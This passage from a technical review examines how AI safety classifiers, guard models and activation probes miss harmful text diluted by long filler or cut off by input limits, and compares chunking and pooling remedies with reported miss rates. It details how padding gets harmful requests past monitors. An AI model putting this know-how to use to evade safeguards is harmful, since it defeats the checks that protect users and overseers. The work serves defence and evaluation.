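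The losses were still smaller than expected from the benchmark, where Llama Guard 3 lost 28 points between 256 and 1,024 words. Ten of these passages together exceed 1,024 words. One likely reason for the smaller losses is that the user's question is easy to find, because the retrieval prompt labels the documents as documents and puts the question last, under its own label.

The two studies also disagree about which filler is worse, though both found only modest effects. Chen and colleagues found recall 2 to 4 points higher with filler on the same topic as the harmful span, and suggest that related text keeps the model sensitive to the risk. She and colleagues found that relevant passages generally disturbed verdicts more than random ones. The choice of models explains part of the disagreement. The one clear exception in the first study was gpt-oss-safeguard, which did better with random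 filler, as did the closely related gpt-oss-20B in the second. Model choice does not fully explain the results for the two Llama Guard models that both studies tested. In the second study, relevant passages disturbed Llama Guard 3 more than random ones on both questions and responses, but disturbed Llama Guard 4 less on questions and more on responses.

The researchers also tried 1,569 harmless questions of the kind that guard models often flag by mistake. About 14% of the verdicts flipped, and two-thirds of those flips were corrections. The passages had again pushed the models towards "safe", which makes them more accurate on harmless questions but less accurate on harmful ones. The researchers suggest that the models may associate encyclopedic prose with harmless text, or may default to "safe" when a complicated input makes the classification uncertain.

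Simple remedies had little effect. Having gpt-oss-120B reason for longer reduced flips by 0.5 points on questions and 1.5 points on responses. With the same setting, the smaller gpt-oss-20B ran out of tokens and returned no verdict in about 20% of cases. Telling the models to ignore retrieved documents reduced flips for three of the five models on questions and for all five on responses. But on questions, a larger share of the remaining flips were for the worse in four of the five models.

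An operator can avoid some of this by having the guard model check the question before the software adds the documents. The documents may need a separate check, but the software can track where they begin and end. When a user pads a prompt by hand, the padding is not marked off from the question.

### Spliced texts and real traffic

Almost all of this evidence comes from texts that researchers assembled by inserting one passage into another. A chatbot would receive 30,000 words of Wikipedia with a threat in the middle only if someone had built that input deliberately. Chen and colleagues list their use of assembled texts as a limitation and plan to collect naturally occurring long texts.

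The construction could bias the results in either direction. An abrupt change of subject may make the harmful span easier to detect than it would be in a coherent document, a possibility Ghorbanpour and Fraser raise about their own prompts. But the Wikipedia filler consists only of passages that several guard models had already classified as safe. Ordinary long documents contain some suspicious-looking passages, so they would probably bias the verdict less towards "safe" and cause more false alarms.

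The recall figures also do not measure how often attacks succeed, because Chen and colleagues did not test whether a chat model would find the buried request and act on it. The figures do not show how much harm an operator would miss in total either, since the benchmark has equal numbers of 256-word and 32,768-word texts, and few services receive such a mix.

Text that models write is a more natural test. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had four language models answer about 2,000 prompts and collected their reasoning traces, the working a model writes before its final answer. They then asked 18 guard models to judge the prompts, traces and answers. The average F1 score was 76 for prompts, 71 for final answers and 66 for traces.

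The gap between prompts and traces is hard to interpret, because F1 depends on how many of the texts are harmful. A classifier that flagged everything would score about 73 on these prompts, 57% of which were harmful, and 63 on the traces, 46% of which were. Comparing traces with final answers is fairer, because 45% of final answers were harmful. WildGuard, which padding affected most in the Wikipedia benchmark, fell from 70 on final answers to 60 on traces, while gpt-oss-safeguard, which padding affected least, fell only from 81 to 80.

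That agreement is suggestive, but Wu and colleagues did not vary length or the share of harmful text. A trace may be hard to judge at any length because it mixes discussion of a harmful request with reasoning about whether to refuse it. *RST-Guarder* (Zhang and Wan, 2026) also reports that guard models perform worse on long responses, which it attributes to both limited semantic understanding and distraction by the surrounding text.

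## Input limits and splitting text into chunks

Every classifier has a limit on how much text it can process at once. If a text is longer, some systems return an error and others silently drop everything past the limit.

A lower threshold may catch a diluted text because the harmful span still affects the score. When truncation removes the harmful span, the classifier scores only the harmless opening, so a threshold low enough to catch the text would also flag that opening on its own. An operator can tell which problem a classifier has by putting the harmful span first and adding filler after it. The score stops changing once the text reaches the input limit if the classifier truncates, but it can keep falling as filler is added if the problem is dilution.

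### A safeguard with a 256-token limit

kNNGuard is a safeguard that needs no training. It stores 50 allowed and 50 rejected examples, finds the 13 that most resemble a new input, and lets them vote, with closer examples counting for more. It does this twice. One branch compares the activations that a language model produces at the last token, and the other compares sentence embeddings, which are vectors from a small separate encoder that summarise what a text is about. If one branch is clearly more confident, kNNGuard uses its score, and otherwise it blends the two.

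In November 2026 Ronchetti audited kNNGuard on inputs of up to about 6,500 tokens. The audit separately tested whether kNNGuard could recognise harmful content and hallucinations (answers that a retrieved document does not support).

The small encoder reads only 256 tokens. Each input in the hallucination test consisted of the document, then a question, then the answer to check. The question began past the limit in 61% to 66% of the medium-length inputs (257 to 1,000 tokens) and in all of the longer ones, so the encoder never received the answer in those inputs.

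However, truncation was not the main reason this branch failed. Its AUROC was about 0.52, no better than chance, even on inputs short enough to fit, and it stayed near chance when Ronchetti switched to an encoder that could read the whole input. A summary of what a text is about contains little information on whether one sentence contradicts another.

The truncated branch did well on harmful content, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.81 on inputs of more than 1,000 tokens. These prompts were harmful more or less throughout, and their first, middle and last 256 tokens were about equally useful for classification. A padded text may have its only harmful sentence at the end, so this result is not evidence that truncation is safe against padding.

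Ronchetti traced the failures of the language model branch to two other causes. The first is that the activations at the last token drift as a text gets longer. Because all the stored examples were short, a long prompt resembled none of them closely. On harmful content, the branch's AUROC fell from 0.78 on short prompts to 0.59 on long ones with one language model, and from 0.71 to 0.52 with another. Giving kNNGuard a second set of stored examples for longer prompts raised the average AUROC on long prompts from 0.55 to 0.72.

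The second cause is dilution, since a single vector has to represent thousands of tokens. Ronchetti took a reading at every 256th token and averaged the two highest scores, which raised the AUROC to 0.83. But these prompts were harmful throughout, so they contained little dilution, and part of the gain may come from using several readings instead of one.

### What providers recommend

The usual advice for long inputs is to split them. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documents two small classifiers for detecting attempts to manipulate a language model. They process up to 512 tokens at a time, and Meta recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning them in parallel. Microsoft's *Content Safety Service*, the reference for the 2023 version of its moderation service, lists a maximum of 10,000 characters per request, or roughly 1,700 English words.

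Some software splits the text automatically. According to LiteLLM's *Azure Content Safety Guardrail*, its gateway splits long prompts at Microsoft's limit before submitting them. An open-source library from RageAgainstThePixel for OpenAI's moderation service lets developers choose the chunk size and how many characters each chunk repeats from the previous one. It stops at the first flagged chunk, which saves requests on harmful texts, but a harmless text still requires a request for every chunk.

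Streaming safeguards also have to check a response in pieces. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API with long-context inputs and streaming outputs* (2024) recommends collecting batches of close to 1,000 characters, keeping words and sentences whole, and carrying some context from each batch into the next.

An input limit is the largest chunk a service will accept, so a developer concerned about padding can send much shorter ones, though this may cost more. Microsoft rounds each request up to the next 1,000 characters when billing, so a chunk of 1,100 characters costs as much as one of 2,000.

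### The procedure

Chunked scoring has two settings. The width W is the number of words in a chunk, and the stride S is the distance from the start of one chunk to the start of the next. If the stride is smaller than the width, neighbouring chunks overlap by W − S words.

1. Put the first chunk at the start of the text and begin each new one S words after the last, until the chunks cover the whole text. For a text of n words, where n is greater than W, this takes ⌈(n − W) / S⌉ + 1 chunks. (The brackets mean rounding up.)
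2. Run the classifier on each chunk separately to get one score per chunk.
3. Flag the text if any chunk scores above the threshold.

The last step is max pooling over chunks instead of tokens. The classifier still pools in its own way inside each chunk, so dilution can still occur there, but it is limited. If a harmful span of h words lies entirely inside one chunk of W words, it makes up h/W of that chunk, however long the whole text is. Cutting an email in half doesn't limit dilution this way, because each half grows with the padding.

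The weak point is the boundary between chunks. Without overlap, a cut through the middle of the span leaves half of it in each chunk and halves the harmful share. With overlap, a span no longer than the overlap always lies whole in at least one chunk. A longer span may still fall across a boundary, but if it touches only two chunks, one of them contains at least

(h + overlap) / 2

words of it. Ronchetti split texts for the encoder into windows of 256 tokens with an overlap of 64, which keeps any sentence of up to 64 tokens intact.

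Suppose a 3,000-word text contains a harmful span of 45 words, words 1,179 to 1,223. As in the earlier example of mean pooling, each harmful word scores +4, each harmless word scores −1, and the classifier flags anything with a mean score above 0. If p is the share of harmful words in a chunk, the chunk's mean score is 5p − 1, so the classifier flags it only if more than 20% of its words are harmful.

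| Width | Overlap | Number of chunks | Highest harmful share in any chunk | Highest score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 (whole text) | none | 1 | 1.5% | −0.93 | no |
| 300 | none | 10 | 7.7% | −0.62 | no |
| 300 | 100 | 15 | 15% | −0.25 | no |
| 150 | none | 20 | 15.3% | −0.23 | no |
| 150 | 50 | 30 | 30% | +0.50 | yes |
| 50 | none | 60 | 46% | +1.30 | yes |

With chunks of 300 words, the classifier misses the span even when it is whole, because 45 words are too small a part of the chunk. The same is true of any width of 225 words or more. With chunks of 150 words, detection depends on where the boundaries fall. Without overlap, a boundary at word 1,200 splits the span into pieces of 22 and 23 words, both too short to detect. An overlap of 50 words adds a chunk from word 1,101 to word 1,250 that contains the whole span, but the classifier then has to read 4,450 words instead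 of 3,000.

The last row makes narrow chunks look better than they are. A boundary still splits the span, but half of the span fills 46% of a chunk. The arithmetic counts each word as separate evidence, whereas a real classifier needs enough of a sentence to interpret it. If a cut falls just before the last word of "the owner of this shop is a crook", the first chunk has no insult and the second has an insult with no target. Narrow chunks also create more chances for a false alarm on harmless texts, and no chunk width helps much when the harm comes from several distant passages combined.

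Some texts need extra material in every chunk. A classifier that judges a chatbot's response in light of the user's question needs that question with each chunk of the response. For the hallucination test, Ronchetti split only the retrieved document and attached the question and answer to each chunk.

### Chunked detection in LongGuard

Chen and colleagues tested chunking on the six guard models they had examined internally. Their method, chunked detection, splits a text into non-overlapping chunks of 64, 128, 256 or 512 words and flags the text if the guard model flags any chunk.

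They combined it with a routing table that sets the width according to the length of the text and whether it is a prompt or a response. To fill in the table, they tried every width on 70% of the Wikipedia benchmark and kept whichever gave the best F1 score for each combination. The table could also say to leave the text whole. In use, the system works like this:

1. The guard model reads the whole text. If it flags the text, that verdict is final.
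2. If it doesn't, the system looks up the width for that kind and length of text.
3. The guard model reads the chunks, and the system flags the text if any chunk is unsafe.

They then ran the six models on five test sets. The first was the remaining 30% of the benchmark, and the second and third were the chatbot responses padded with Wikipedia passages. The fourth had harmful requests inside harmless text written by a language model. In the fifth, each prompt gave many harmful demonstrations before the harmful request. This set tests long inputs more than padding, because much of the added text is harmful. The table averages the five results for each model, using F1 for the first three sets and recall for the other two, which contain no harmless texts.

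| Guard model | Whole text | With chunked detection | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NemotronGuard V3 | 42.7 | 82.7 | +40.0 |
| NemotronGuard V2 | 39.1 | 79.0 | +40.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 55.9 | 82.3 | +26.4 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.4 | 86.1 | +22.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 87.2 | 89.0 | +1.8 |
| PolyGuard | 82.3 | 82.3 | −0.1 |
| Mean | 61.8 | 83.6 | +21.8 |

Chunking raised the weak models to about the level of the strong ones, which had little room to improve. PolyGuard even lost about two points on one set of padded responses. It flags harmless short texts more often than the other models do, so splitting a long text into chunks gives it many chances for false alarms.

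About 3 of the 21.8 points of average gain come from one result that has a cause other than reversing dilution. YuFeng-XGuard's recall on the prompts with harmful demonstrations rose from 11% to 100%, but only because its output on the whole prompts usually contained no verdict. Chen and colleagues attribute the missing verdicts to the model imitating the demonstrations instead of classifying them.

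The gains carried over to other kinds of filler, although the researchers had fitted the routing table only on English Wikipedia. Averaged across the six models, chunked detection raised F1 from 47 to 71 with conversation as filler, from 68 to 80 with code and from 57 to 74 with Chinese text.

### How much the width and the routing matter

Chen and colleagues also tested each width on its own, without routing. The table shows mean F1 for the six models on the Wikipedia benchmark.

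| Length of text | Whole text | 64-word chunks | 128-word chunks | 256-word chunks | 512-word chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 words | 82.7 | 81.5 | 81.9 | 81.7 | 81.7 |
| 1,024 words | 73.8 | 79.9 | 79.9 | 79.2 | 77.8 |
| 4,096 words | 59.8 | 79.5 | 79.8 | 79.4 | 78.2 |
| 32,768 words | 40.2 | 76.1 | 77.4 | 78.1 | 77.5 |

On long texts, whether to split the text matters far more than how wide the chunks are. A 64-word chunk can have eight times the harmful share of a 512-word chunk, but the F1 scores are within about two points of each other, because many small chunks raise more false alarms, which offset the extra harmful texts they catch. Differences of one point are probably not meaningful, since a 256-word text fits in a single 256-word chunk and should score the same whether or not it is split, yet the two scores differ by a point.

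Routing also made little difference. The best fixed setting raised the average over the five test sets from 61.8 to 82.2, and the complete system added only 1.4 points. An operator who doesn't want to fit a table for every guard model could get most of the benefit from one sensible width.

The F1 scores on the longest texts are less impressive than they look, because 58% of the benchmark's texts at every length are harmful and a classifier that flagged everything would score 73. At 32,768 words, chunking raises the models' scores from far below 73 to only slightly above it. Chunked detection scored 76 on one set of padded responses, which is better evidence because only a third of those responses are harmful and flagging everything would score 50.

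### A rule that can only add flags

LongGuard's procedure keeps every flag from the first reading, so chunking can change a verdict from "safe" to "unsafe" but never the reverse. It therefore cannot reduce recall or correct a false alarm. On the main benchmark, the false positive rate rose from 17% to 29%.

On one set of padded responses, however, the false positive rate fell from 25% to 24%, which should be impossible under this rule. This probably happened because an output with no verdict counts as a false positive when the text is harmless. Such an output is not an "unsafe" verdict, so the system goes on to check the chunks, and if the guard model classifies them all as safe, the false positive is removed.

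Sharpened attention heads gave lower false positive rates on the padded responses, probably for the same reason. Sharpening uses the same rule and cannot remove a real flag, so the lower rates may reflect more readable outputs rather than a better ability to distinguish harmful texts from harmless ones.

Reading the whole text first also increases the number of tokens processed. The complete system processes 1.4 times as many tokens as a single reading for texts of 256 words and 2.9 times as many for texts of 32,768 words. A long text that passes the first reading goes through the guard model again in pieces, and each piece needs its own copy of the model's instructions. The first reading helps very little, since removing the rule that keeps its flags lowered the average over the five test sets by only 0.1 points.

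### One harmful passage among three harmless ones

Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran an independent test of chunking in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*. They studied whether language models will perform an innocent task, such as translation, on harmful material that a user supplies. As part of the study, in March 2026, they measured how well separate safeguards stop such material before it reaches the model.

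The researchers used 94 hateful passages written by a language model without safety training. They placed each one second in a sequence of four passages, where the other three were always the same news passages of 250 to 350 words. The hateful passage made up about a fifth of the text. Four safeguards checked the input, first as a whole and then in chunks of at most 300 words. If a safeguard let the input through, one of nine language models was told to translate it, and two people judged whether the response was harmful.

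The results are therefore rates of harmful responses, which depend on the language model as well as the safeguard. Google's Gemma refused so often that no more than 9 of the 94 passages produced a harmful translation with any safeguard. Alibaba's Qwen3 translated almost everything it received, so its results best indicate what the safeguards missed. The table converts Qwen3's rates into numbers of passages.

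| Safeguard | Harmful passage alone | Four passages, checked whole | Four passages, checked in chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (2023) | 5 | 88 | 32 |
| Llama Guard 2 (2024) | 0 | 92 | 16 |
| Llama Guard 3 (2024) | 0 | 74 | 3 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0 | 5 | 1 |

Each harmful translation means the safeguard missed the passage, so these are minimum numbers of misses. When it checked each text whole, Llama Guard 3 missed at least 79% of the passages, compared with 62% of harmful samples in the Wikipedia benchmark's 1,024-word texts, which are about the same length.

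Chunking helped every safeguard, but results didn't fully return to the level seen when the passages were tested on their own. The test's layout probably favoured chunking. If the cuts came every 300 words, the first one fell within about 50 words of the start of the harmful passage, so most of the passage ended up in the second chunk and made up well over half of it. A cut through the middle of the passage would have been a harder test.

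OpenAI's service held up much better than the Llama Guard models, with at most 5 of the 94 passages getting past it and drawing a harmful response from any model. This result does not match the paper's introduction, which reports a drop in detection of 25 points or more for all four safeguards. The comparison with Llama Guard is also not entirely fair, because the researchers had used the same OpenAI service to select the passages, keeping only those it flagged. This guaranteed its perfect score on the passages alone, and its scores may also have started further above its threshold than those of the other safeguards did.

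The safeguard tests included no harmless inputs, so a safeguard that flagged every chunk would have achieved a perfect score. The tests showed an improvement from chunking but did not measure whether it also caused more false alarms.

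## Maximum and sliding-window pooling in activation probes and streaming classifiers

Chunked scoring runs a classifier again on every chunk, whereas an activation probe can score every token while the monitored model reads the text, with almost no extra computation. The developer then only has to choose a pooling rule, which combines the scores. When Google DeepMind hid cyberattack requests in very long prompts, a probe with one pooling rule missed 99% of them, while a probe with another missed none but flagged 82% of harmless prompts.

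### A score for every token

For the token at position t, a linear probe computes

zₜ = w · xₜ + b

where xₜ is the list of activations at that token, w is a list of weights learned in training and b is a constant. A text of 10,000 tokens gives 10,000 scores. A guard model combines its evidence inside the network, but a probe's pooling is a short calculation on this list, which the developer can change even after training.

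The token scores still depend on context. Because a GPT-style model processes text from left to right, filler after the harmful span leaves the span's scores unchanged, while filler before it may raise or lower them. Pooling can preserve a high score, but it cannot produce one when every token scores low.

### From the mean to rolling windows

The table shows the results of applying six pooling rules to three 10,000-token texts. As in the earlier example, harmful tokens score +4, harmless tokens score −1, and the probe flags a text if its pooled score is above 0. In the harmless text, one technical term scores +4 by mistake.

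| Pooling rule | 50-token harmful span | 3-token harmful span | Harmless text with one stray token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Moving average, then maximum | 4.0 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| Attention | 1.1 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| Maximum | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Maximum of 10-token means | 4.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Maximum of 40-token means | 4.0 | −0.6 | −0.9 |

The moving average gives each new token half the weight. The attention row uses a logit of 5 for each token that scores +4 and a logit of 0 for the rest.

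Mean pooling misses both harmful spans, and max pooling does not distinguish them from a stray high-scoring token. The other pooling rules are meant to avoid both errors.

In 2025 Cunningham and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, repaired a mean-pooled probe without retraining it. They turned each token's score into a probability sₜ and kept an exponential moving average (EMA), a running average in which older tokens count for less and less:

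EMAₜ = α sₜ + (1 − α) EMAₜ₋₁

The average starts at 0, and α is 0.5. The text's score is the highest value the average reaches. The last five tokens carry 97% of the weight, so filler before them has little effect on the average. If the other tokens have a probability of 0, a single token with a probability of 1 raises the average only to 0.5, while three in a row raise it to 0.875.

On prompts about biological weapons, the probe performed worse than the smallest separate classifier before the change. After it, the probe performed between two larger classifiers, which used about 2% and 9% as much compute as the main model. The prompts included attacks by human testers, but those testers had been attacking other classifiers and did not know about the probe.

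This design is weak because training on averages does not require any single token's score to be right, and an error that cancels out in the average can still determine the maximum. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* tests this mismatch by fitting probes to average activations and scoring them by the maximum. These probes never did better than probes that read only the last token.

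Attention probes avoid the mismatch by learning the weights and the scores together. They can learn to give most filler little weight, but they still compute a weighted mean, so enough filler will dilute the result. In the table, the attention probe detects the 50-token span but misses the 3-token one.

MultiMax, which Kramár and colleagues use to prevent dilution, takes the highest token score under each of several learned vectors, or heads, and adds these scores up. But because each head counts only its highest-scoring token, a longer harmless text has more chances to score high by accident.

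The remaining design averages over short windows before taking the maximum. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, introduced it for probes under the name "max of rolling means", with windows of 40 tokens. Kramár and colleagues use windows of 10 and an attention-weighted mean inside each:

window score = Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ

Both sums cover only the tokens in the window, so filler elsewhere doesn't affect the weighting. This amounts to chunked scoring with a width of 10 and a stride of 1. Because a window starts at every token, at least one window contains the whole of any short span. A stray token now has to outweigh its neighbours, but so does a very short harmful span, which is why the 40-token window misses the 3-token span in the table.

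### Cyberattack requests in million-token prompts

Kramár and colleagues compared these designs as monitors for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained each design 100 times from different random starting points on 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short single prompts and none of them long. They then used other short prompts to choose the best copy of each design and its threshold.

The study's long test prompts were short requests surrounded by open-source code. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The attacks were built in a similar way, with the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code. The short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens, so the harmful share of a long attack was probably 1% at most.

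| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Moving average, then maximum | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Maximum of rolling means (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long text too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
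| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The mean and attention probes did reasonably well on short attacks but missed almost all of the long ones, so a test on short prompts would not have revealed the problem. Every design that took a maximum caught at least 97% of the long attacks. The activations at the harmful tokens were therefore still distinctive in a prompt of about a million tokens, and the mean and attention probes failed because of their pooling.

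The paper's explanation does not match its figures on one point. It introduces MultiMax as a remedy for "overtriggering" by attention probes on long inputs, which would mean false alarms. But the attention probe flagged none of the long harmless prompts and missed 88% of the long attacks. Dilution would produce this pattern, and the paper mentions dilution when it describes MultiMax.

The rates for long attacks are all multiples of 1/231, except in the row for training on long text. If there were 231 attacks, the selected probe missed seven and the moving average missed four, so their order could easily change in another sample. The attention probe missed 203, and the difference between it and either of the others is much too large to be chance.

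Some of the false positives on long prompts may come from thresholds that suit only short ones. Kramár and colleagues repeated the selection with a fifth of the weight on missed attacks, which favours higher thresholds. The 20-head MultiMax probe then flagged 23% of the long harmless prompts instead of 82%, and still missed only 0.9% of the long attacks. The selected design flagged 0.4% of the harmless prompts and missed 10% of the attacks. The threshold may not explain the whole change, because the new weights could also have led to a different choice among the 100 trained copies.

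The attention probe's threshold, by contrast, may have been too high for long prompts. The probe flagged no long harmless prompts, so a lower threshold for long prompts might have caught more attacks with few added false positives, as it did for the mean-pooled detector that Bosco and Srinivasan recalibrated. Kramár and colleagues do not report recall on long attacks at a fixed false positive rate, so the size of any gain is unknown.

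The selected probe resisted filler but was not robust in general. It missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42% of the prompts in an adaptive red-teaming test, in which a language model had reworded short attacks to make them look innocent. An automated check confirmed that the reworded prompts still drew harmful answers. These prompts were not long, so better handling of length could not have helped.

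Some designs did better on the reworded prompts, but usually flagged far more harmless text too. A probe trained with attention and run with MultiMax missed only 4% of the reworded prompts, but it flagged 70% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The rolling-means probe run with MultiMax was a more attractive compromise, missing 23% of the reworded prompts and flagging 1.8% of the long harmless ones. Kramár and colleagues did not choose it because its results varied much more between training runs.

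### Training on long text

Adding long prompts to the training data reduced the attention probe's miss rate on long attacks from 88% to 1.3%. Attention pooling can therefore work on million-token inputs if the probe is trained on long prompts.

For a 50-token harmful span to keep half the weight in the probe's weighted mean, its attention logits must be 5.3 higher than the filler's in a text of 10,000 tokens, and 9.8 higher in a text of 900,000 tokens. When a probe is trained only on short prompts, widening this gap in logits beyond what those prompts require barely lowers the training loss, so the probe may have learned a gap too small for long texts.

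Training on long text cost 22 times as much. The activations for the whole training set no longer fit in the chips' memory, so Kramár and colleagues had to build a system to move them in and out. They wanted to avoid this expense because they trained 100 copies of every design. A company that needs only a few probes might accept the extra cost, since it applies to training and not to each user prompt.

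They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to try about 2,500 probe designs. Starting from an attention probe, it soon arrived at a version of MultiMax with an adjustable weight for each head. Its final design missed 4.8% of the long attacks and flagged 1.7% of the long harmless prompts. They trained the final probe only on short text, but the search used some long prompts to judge candidates.

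All the long test prompts contained code, so other filler might give different results. Attention may still be the better choice when prompt length does not change between training and use. On a set of public classification tasks, attention probes had a median AUROC of 0.983, only slightly higher than the 0.979 for both MultiMax and rolling means.

### Evidence spread over a whole conversation

McKenzie and colleagues got a less favourable result for maximum pooling. They trained probes on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to recognise high-stakes conversations, in which the model's answer could have serious consequences for someone, as medical or investment advice can. They used synthetic training texts of roughly 20 to 200 words, then tested the probes on six outside datasets.

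Attention, the softmax-weighted mean and the plain mean did best. The maximum and the maximum of rolling means did worse, though they came close on a set of doctor-patient conversations. McKenzie and colleagues explain that the stakes often depend on context from the whole conversation, while a maximum depends only on the highest-scoring part. They suggest that specific words may be enough to determine the stakes in the medical conversations.

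Judging whether a conversation is high-stakes is a different task from finding a harmful span. A request for instructions to attack a computer remains harmful even when a million tokens of code surround it. But a frightening word in a conversation about a film may not make the conversation high-stakes, and a probe needs the harmless text to classify it correctly. Pooling that lets harmless text lower the score therefore helps with this task, but it also makes a probe vulnerable to padding.

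Even so, the attention probe's sensitivity to context caused errors in hand-written tests. An innocuous request before a high-stakes one could lower the probe's score, and the word "emergency" in a trivial question could raise it above the threshold. McKenzie and colleagues give examples of these errors but do not report how often they occur.

He and colleagues later tested several designs on both kinds of task. They measured log-space AUROC, which summarises recall at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10% and gives more weight to the low end than ordinary AUROC does. The table shows average scores for Llama 3.1 8B over the six high-stakes datasets and over seven tests that compare requests about chemical weapons with harmless text.

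| Pooling rule | High-stakes conversations | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 67.1 | 55.7 |
| Softmax-weighted mean | 67.7 | 67.0 |
| Attention | 69.7 | 75.1 |
| Maximum of rolling means, with attention | 62.8 | 70.2 |
| Mean of the top windows | 66.5 | 81.7 |

Mean pooling beats the rolling-means design at detecting high-stakes texts but loses to it by a wide margin on chemical weapons. Length is one likely reason, since the weapons exchanges averaged about 3,000 tokens and the high-stakes texts about 300, and shorter texts leave much less room for dilution. He and colleagues also point to the looser definition of high stakes, which makes it harder to specify what the probe should detect.

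Keeping only the highest-scoring window also works poorly when harmless texts share vocabulary with harmful ones. On biology conversations, some of which broke the rules, the maximum of rolling means scored 19.6, while the mean of the top windows scored 68.3. The maximum of rolling means scored 93.4 on a biology test whose harmless examples were ordinary chatbot conversations. Technical terms in legitimate discussions can apparently produce a high-scoring window by themselves.

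The mean of the top windows is the top-k rule from the earlier example, with k = 8 and windows of 16 tokens. He et al. describe it as requiring several windows to support a verdict. But the windows overlap, so eight consecutive ones cover only 23 tokens, and a single sentence, harmful or harmless, can fill all eight places. A harmless sentence full of technical terms can therefore still cause a false alarm. He et al. reduced that risk by penalising uneven scores on harmless training examples, but they report that long, legitimate conversations between experts remain a problem. They also warn that an attacker might weaken the signal by mixing harmless text into the harmful passage, though they did not test this attack.

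Maximum pooling does better at detecting hallucinations, where one false phrase can make an answer wrong. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), it beat mean pooling in all twelve combinations of language model and dataset, by an average of 1.5 to 2.1 AUROC points on the four question-answering benchmarks. Like Kurita and colleagues' toxicity model, that network takes the maximum of each internal feature, so added text could still change its classification.

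### Scoring a response as the model writes it

A streaming classifier scores a response after every token or every few tokens, using the text so far, and the system can stop the response as soon as a score passes the threshold. One high score is enough, so the system in effect uses the maximum score over time. Harmless text that would have come later cannot dilute the high score, because the response ends before the model generates that text.

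*Kelp* (2025) builds this into training. Its training data has only one label for each response, so the method pushes the scores of the first few tokens towards "safe" and those of the last few towards the label. It also trains against scores dropping back to "safe" after they have reached "harmful".

A long harmless opening can still dilute the harmful text that follows if the classifier averages over everything so far. The network's attention may also dilute it before any pooling. Qwen3Guard-Stream classifies each token, yet its recall on the Wikipedia benchmark fell from 85% to 18% as the texts grew longer.

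*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's solution to the averaging problem. The system guards Claude, Anthropic's language model, against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The previous version had separate classifiers for prompts and responses. The new one scores the response together with the prompt, which makes disguised responses easier to recognise but also exposes the classifier to any filler in the prompt.

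Their linear probe uses activations from every layer of the model. During training, it averages the scores of the latest 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If harmless tokens score −1 and harmful ones score +4, this average rises above 0 at the fourth harmful token, whether the text opens with 100 harmless tokens or 100,000. The window limits false alarms from isolated tokens and keeps distant filler out of the score.

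When the probe is in use, an exponential moving average replaces the window so that the system stores only one number between tokens. He and colleagues follow this design and give each new token a weight of 0.1. The latest 16 tokens then have about four-fifths of the total weight, and the average in the example rises above 0 at the third harmful token.

### A training loss that ignores harmless openings

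The probe must score every position, but each training label covers a whole exchange. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions, ordinary training labels that paragraph harmful in one case and harmless in the other, which pushes the probe's estimate for it towards 50%.

Cunningham and colleagues solve this by weighting the error at each position according to how harmful the probe thinks the text is there:

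loss = Σ wₜ × errorₜ, where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ⱼ/τ)

The error is the usual cross-entropy, which is large when the probe is confidently wrong about the label. Training uses τ = 1. The weights apply to the errors in training, not to the scores, so they do not make the finished probe use softmax pooling.

For example, suppose a harmful exchange has 100 harmless positions that score −4, followed by 20 harmful ones that score +4. These scores are correct, but every position is labeled harmful. The plain average of the losses is 3.35, almost all of it from the opening. The weighted loss is 0.025, because each harmful position counts about 3,000 times as much as a harmless one. Training therefore does little to raise the scores of the opening.

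In a harmless exchange, the same weights heavily penalize false alarms. If one position out of 120 scores +4 and the rest score −4, the unweighted average loss is 0.05, while the weighted loss is 3.9. This penalty fits how the classifier works in practice, since a single false alarm is enough to stop a response.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about weapons. They set the threshold so that the probe refused 0.1% of ordinary chatbot conversations. Window averaging and weighted errors each reduced the share of successful attacks, and using both reduced it the most, to about 1.4%. The best window was around 16 tokens, and much shorter or longer windows gave worse results.

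They also trained probes directly on the running maximum, which matches the stopping rule more closely. These probes did worse than those trained with weighted errors, even when they introduced the maximum gradually during training. The maximum may be hard to train with here for the same reason as in McFee and colleagues' sound detectors.

These tests provide little evidence about very long inputs, because the researchers cut all exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens. The attacks were also recordings, so nobody had designed them to defeat this probe. The probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than separate language model classifiers did, which suggests that technical vocabulary still caused false positives despite window averaging.

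Human testers later made about 198,000 attempts against Anthropic's full system, in which the probe sends suspicious exchanges to a second classifier. They found one attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions. None of the published figures measures the effect of padding alone. In He and colleagues' comparison, the probe's design scored 65.9 on high-stakes conversations and 78.9 on chemical weapons, both slightly lower than the scores for the mean of the top windows.

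### Short harmful answers and late starts

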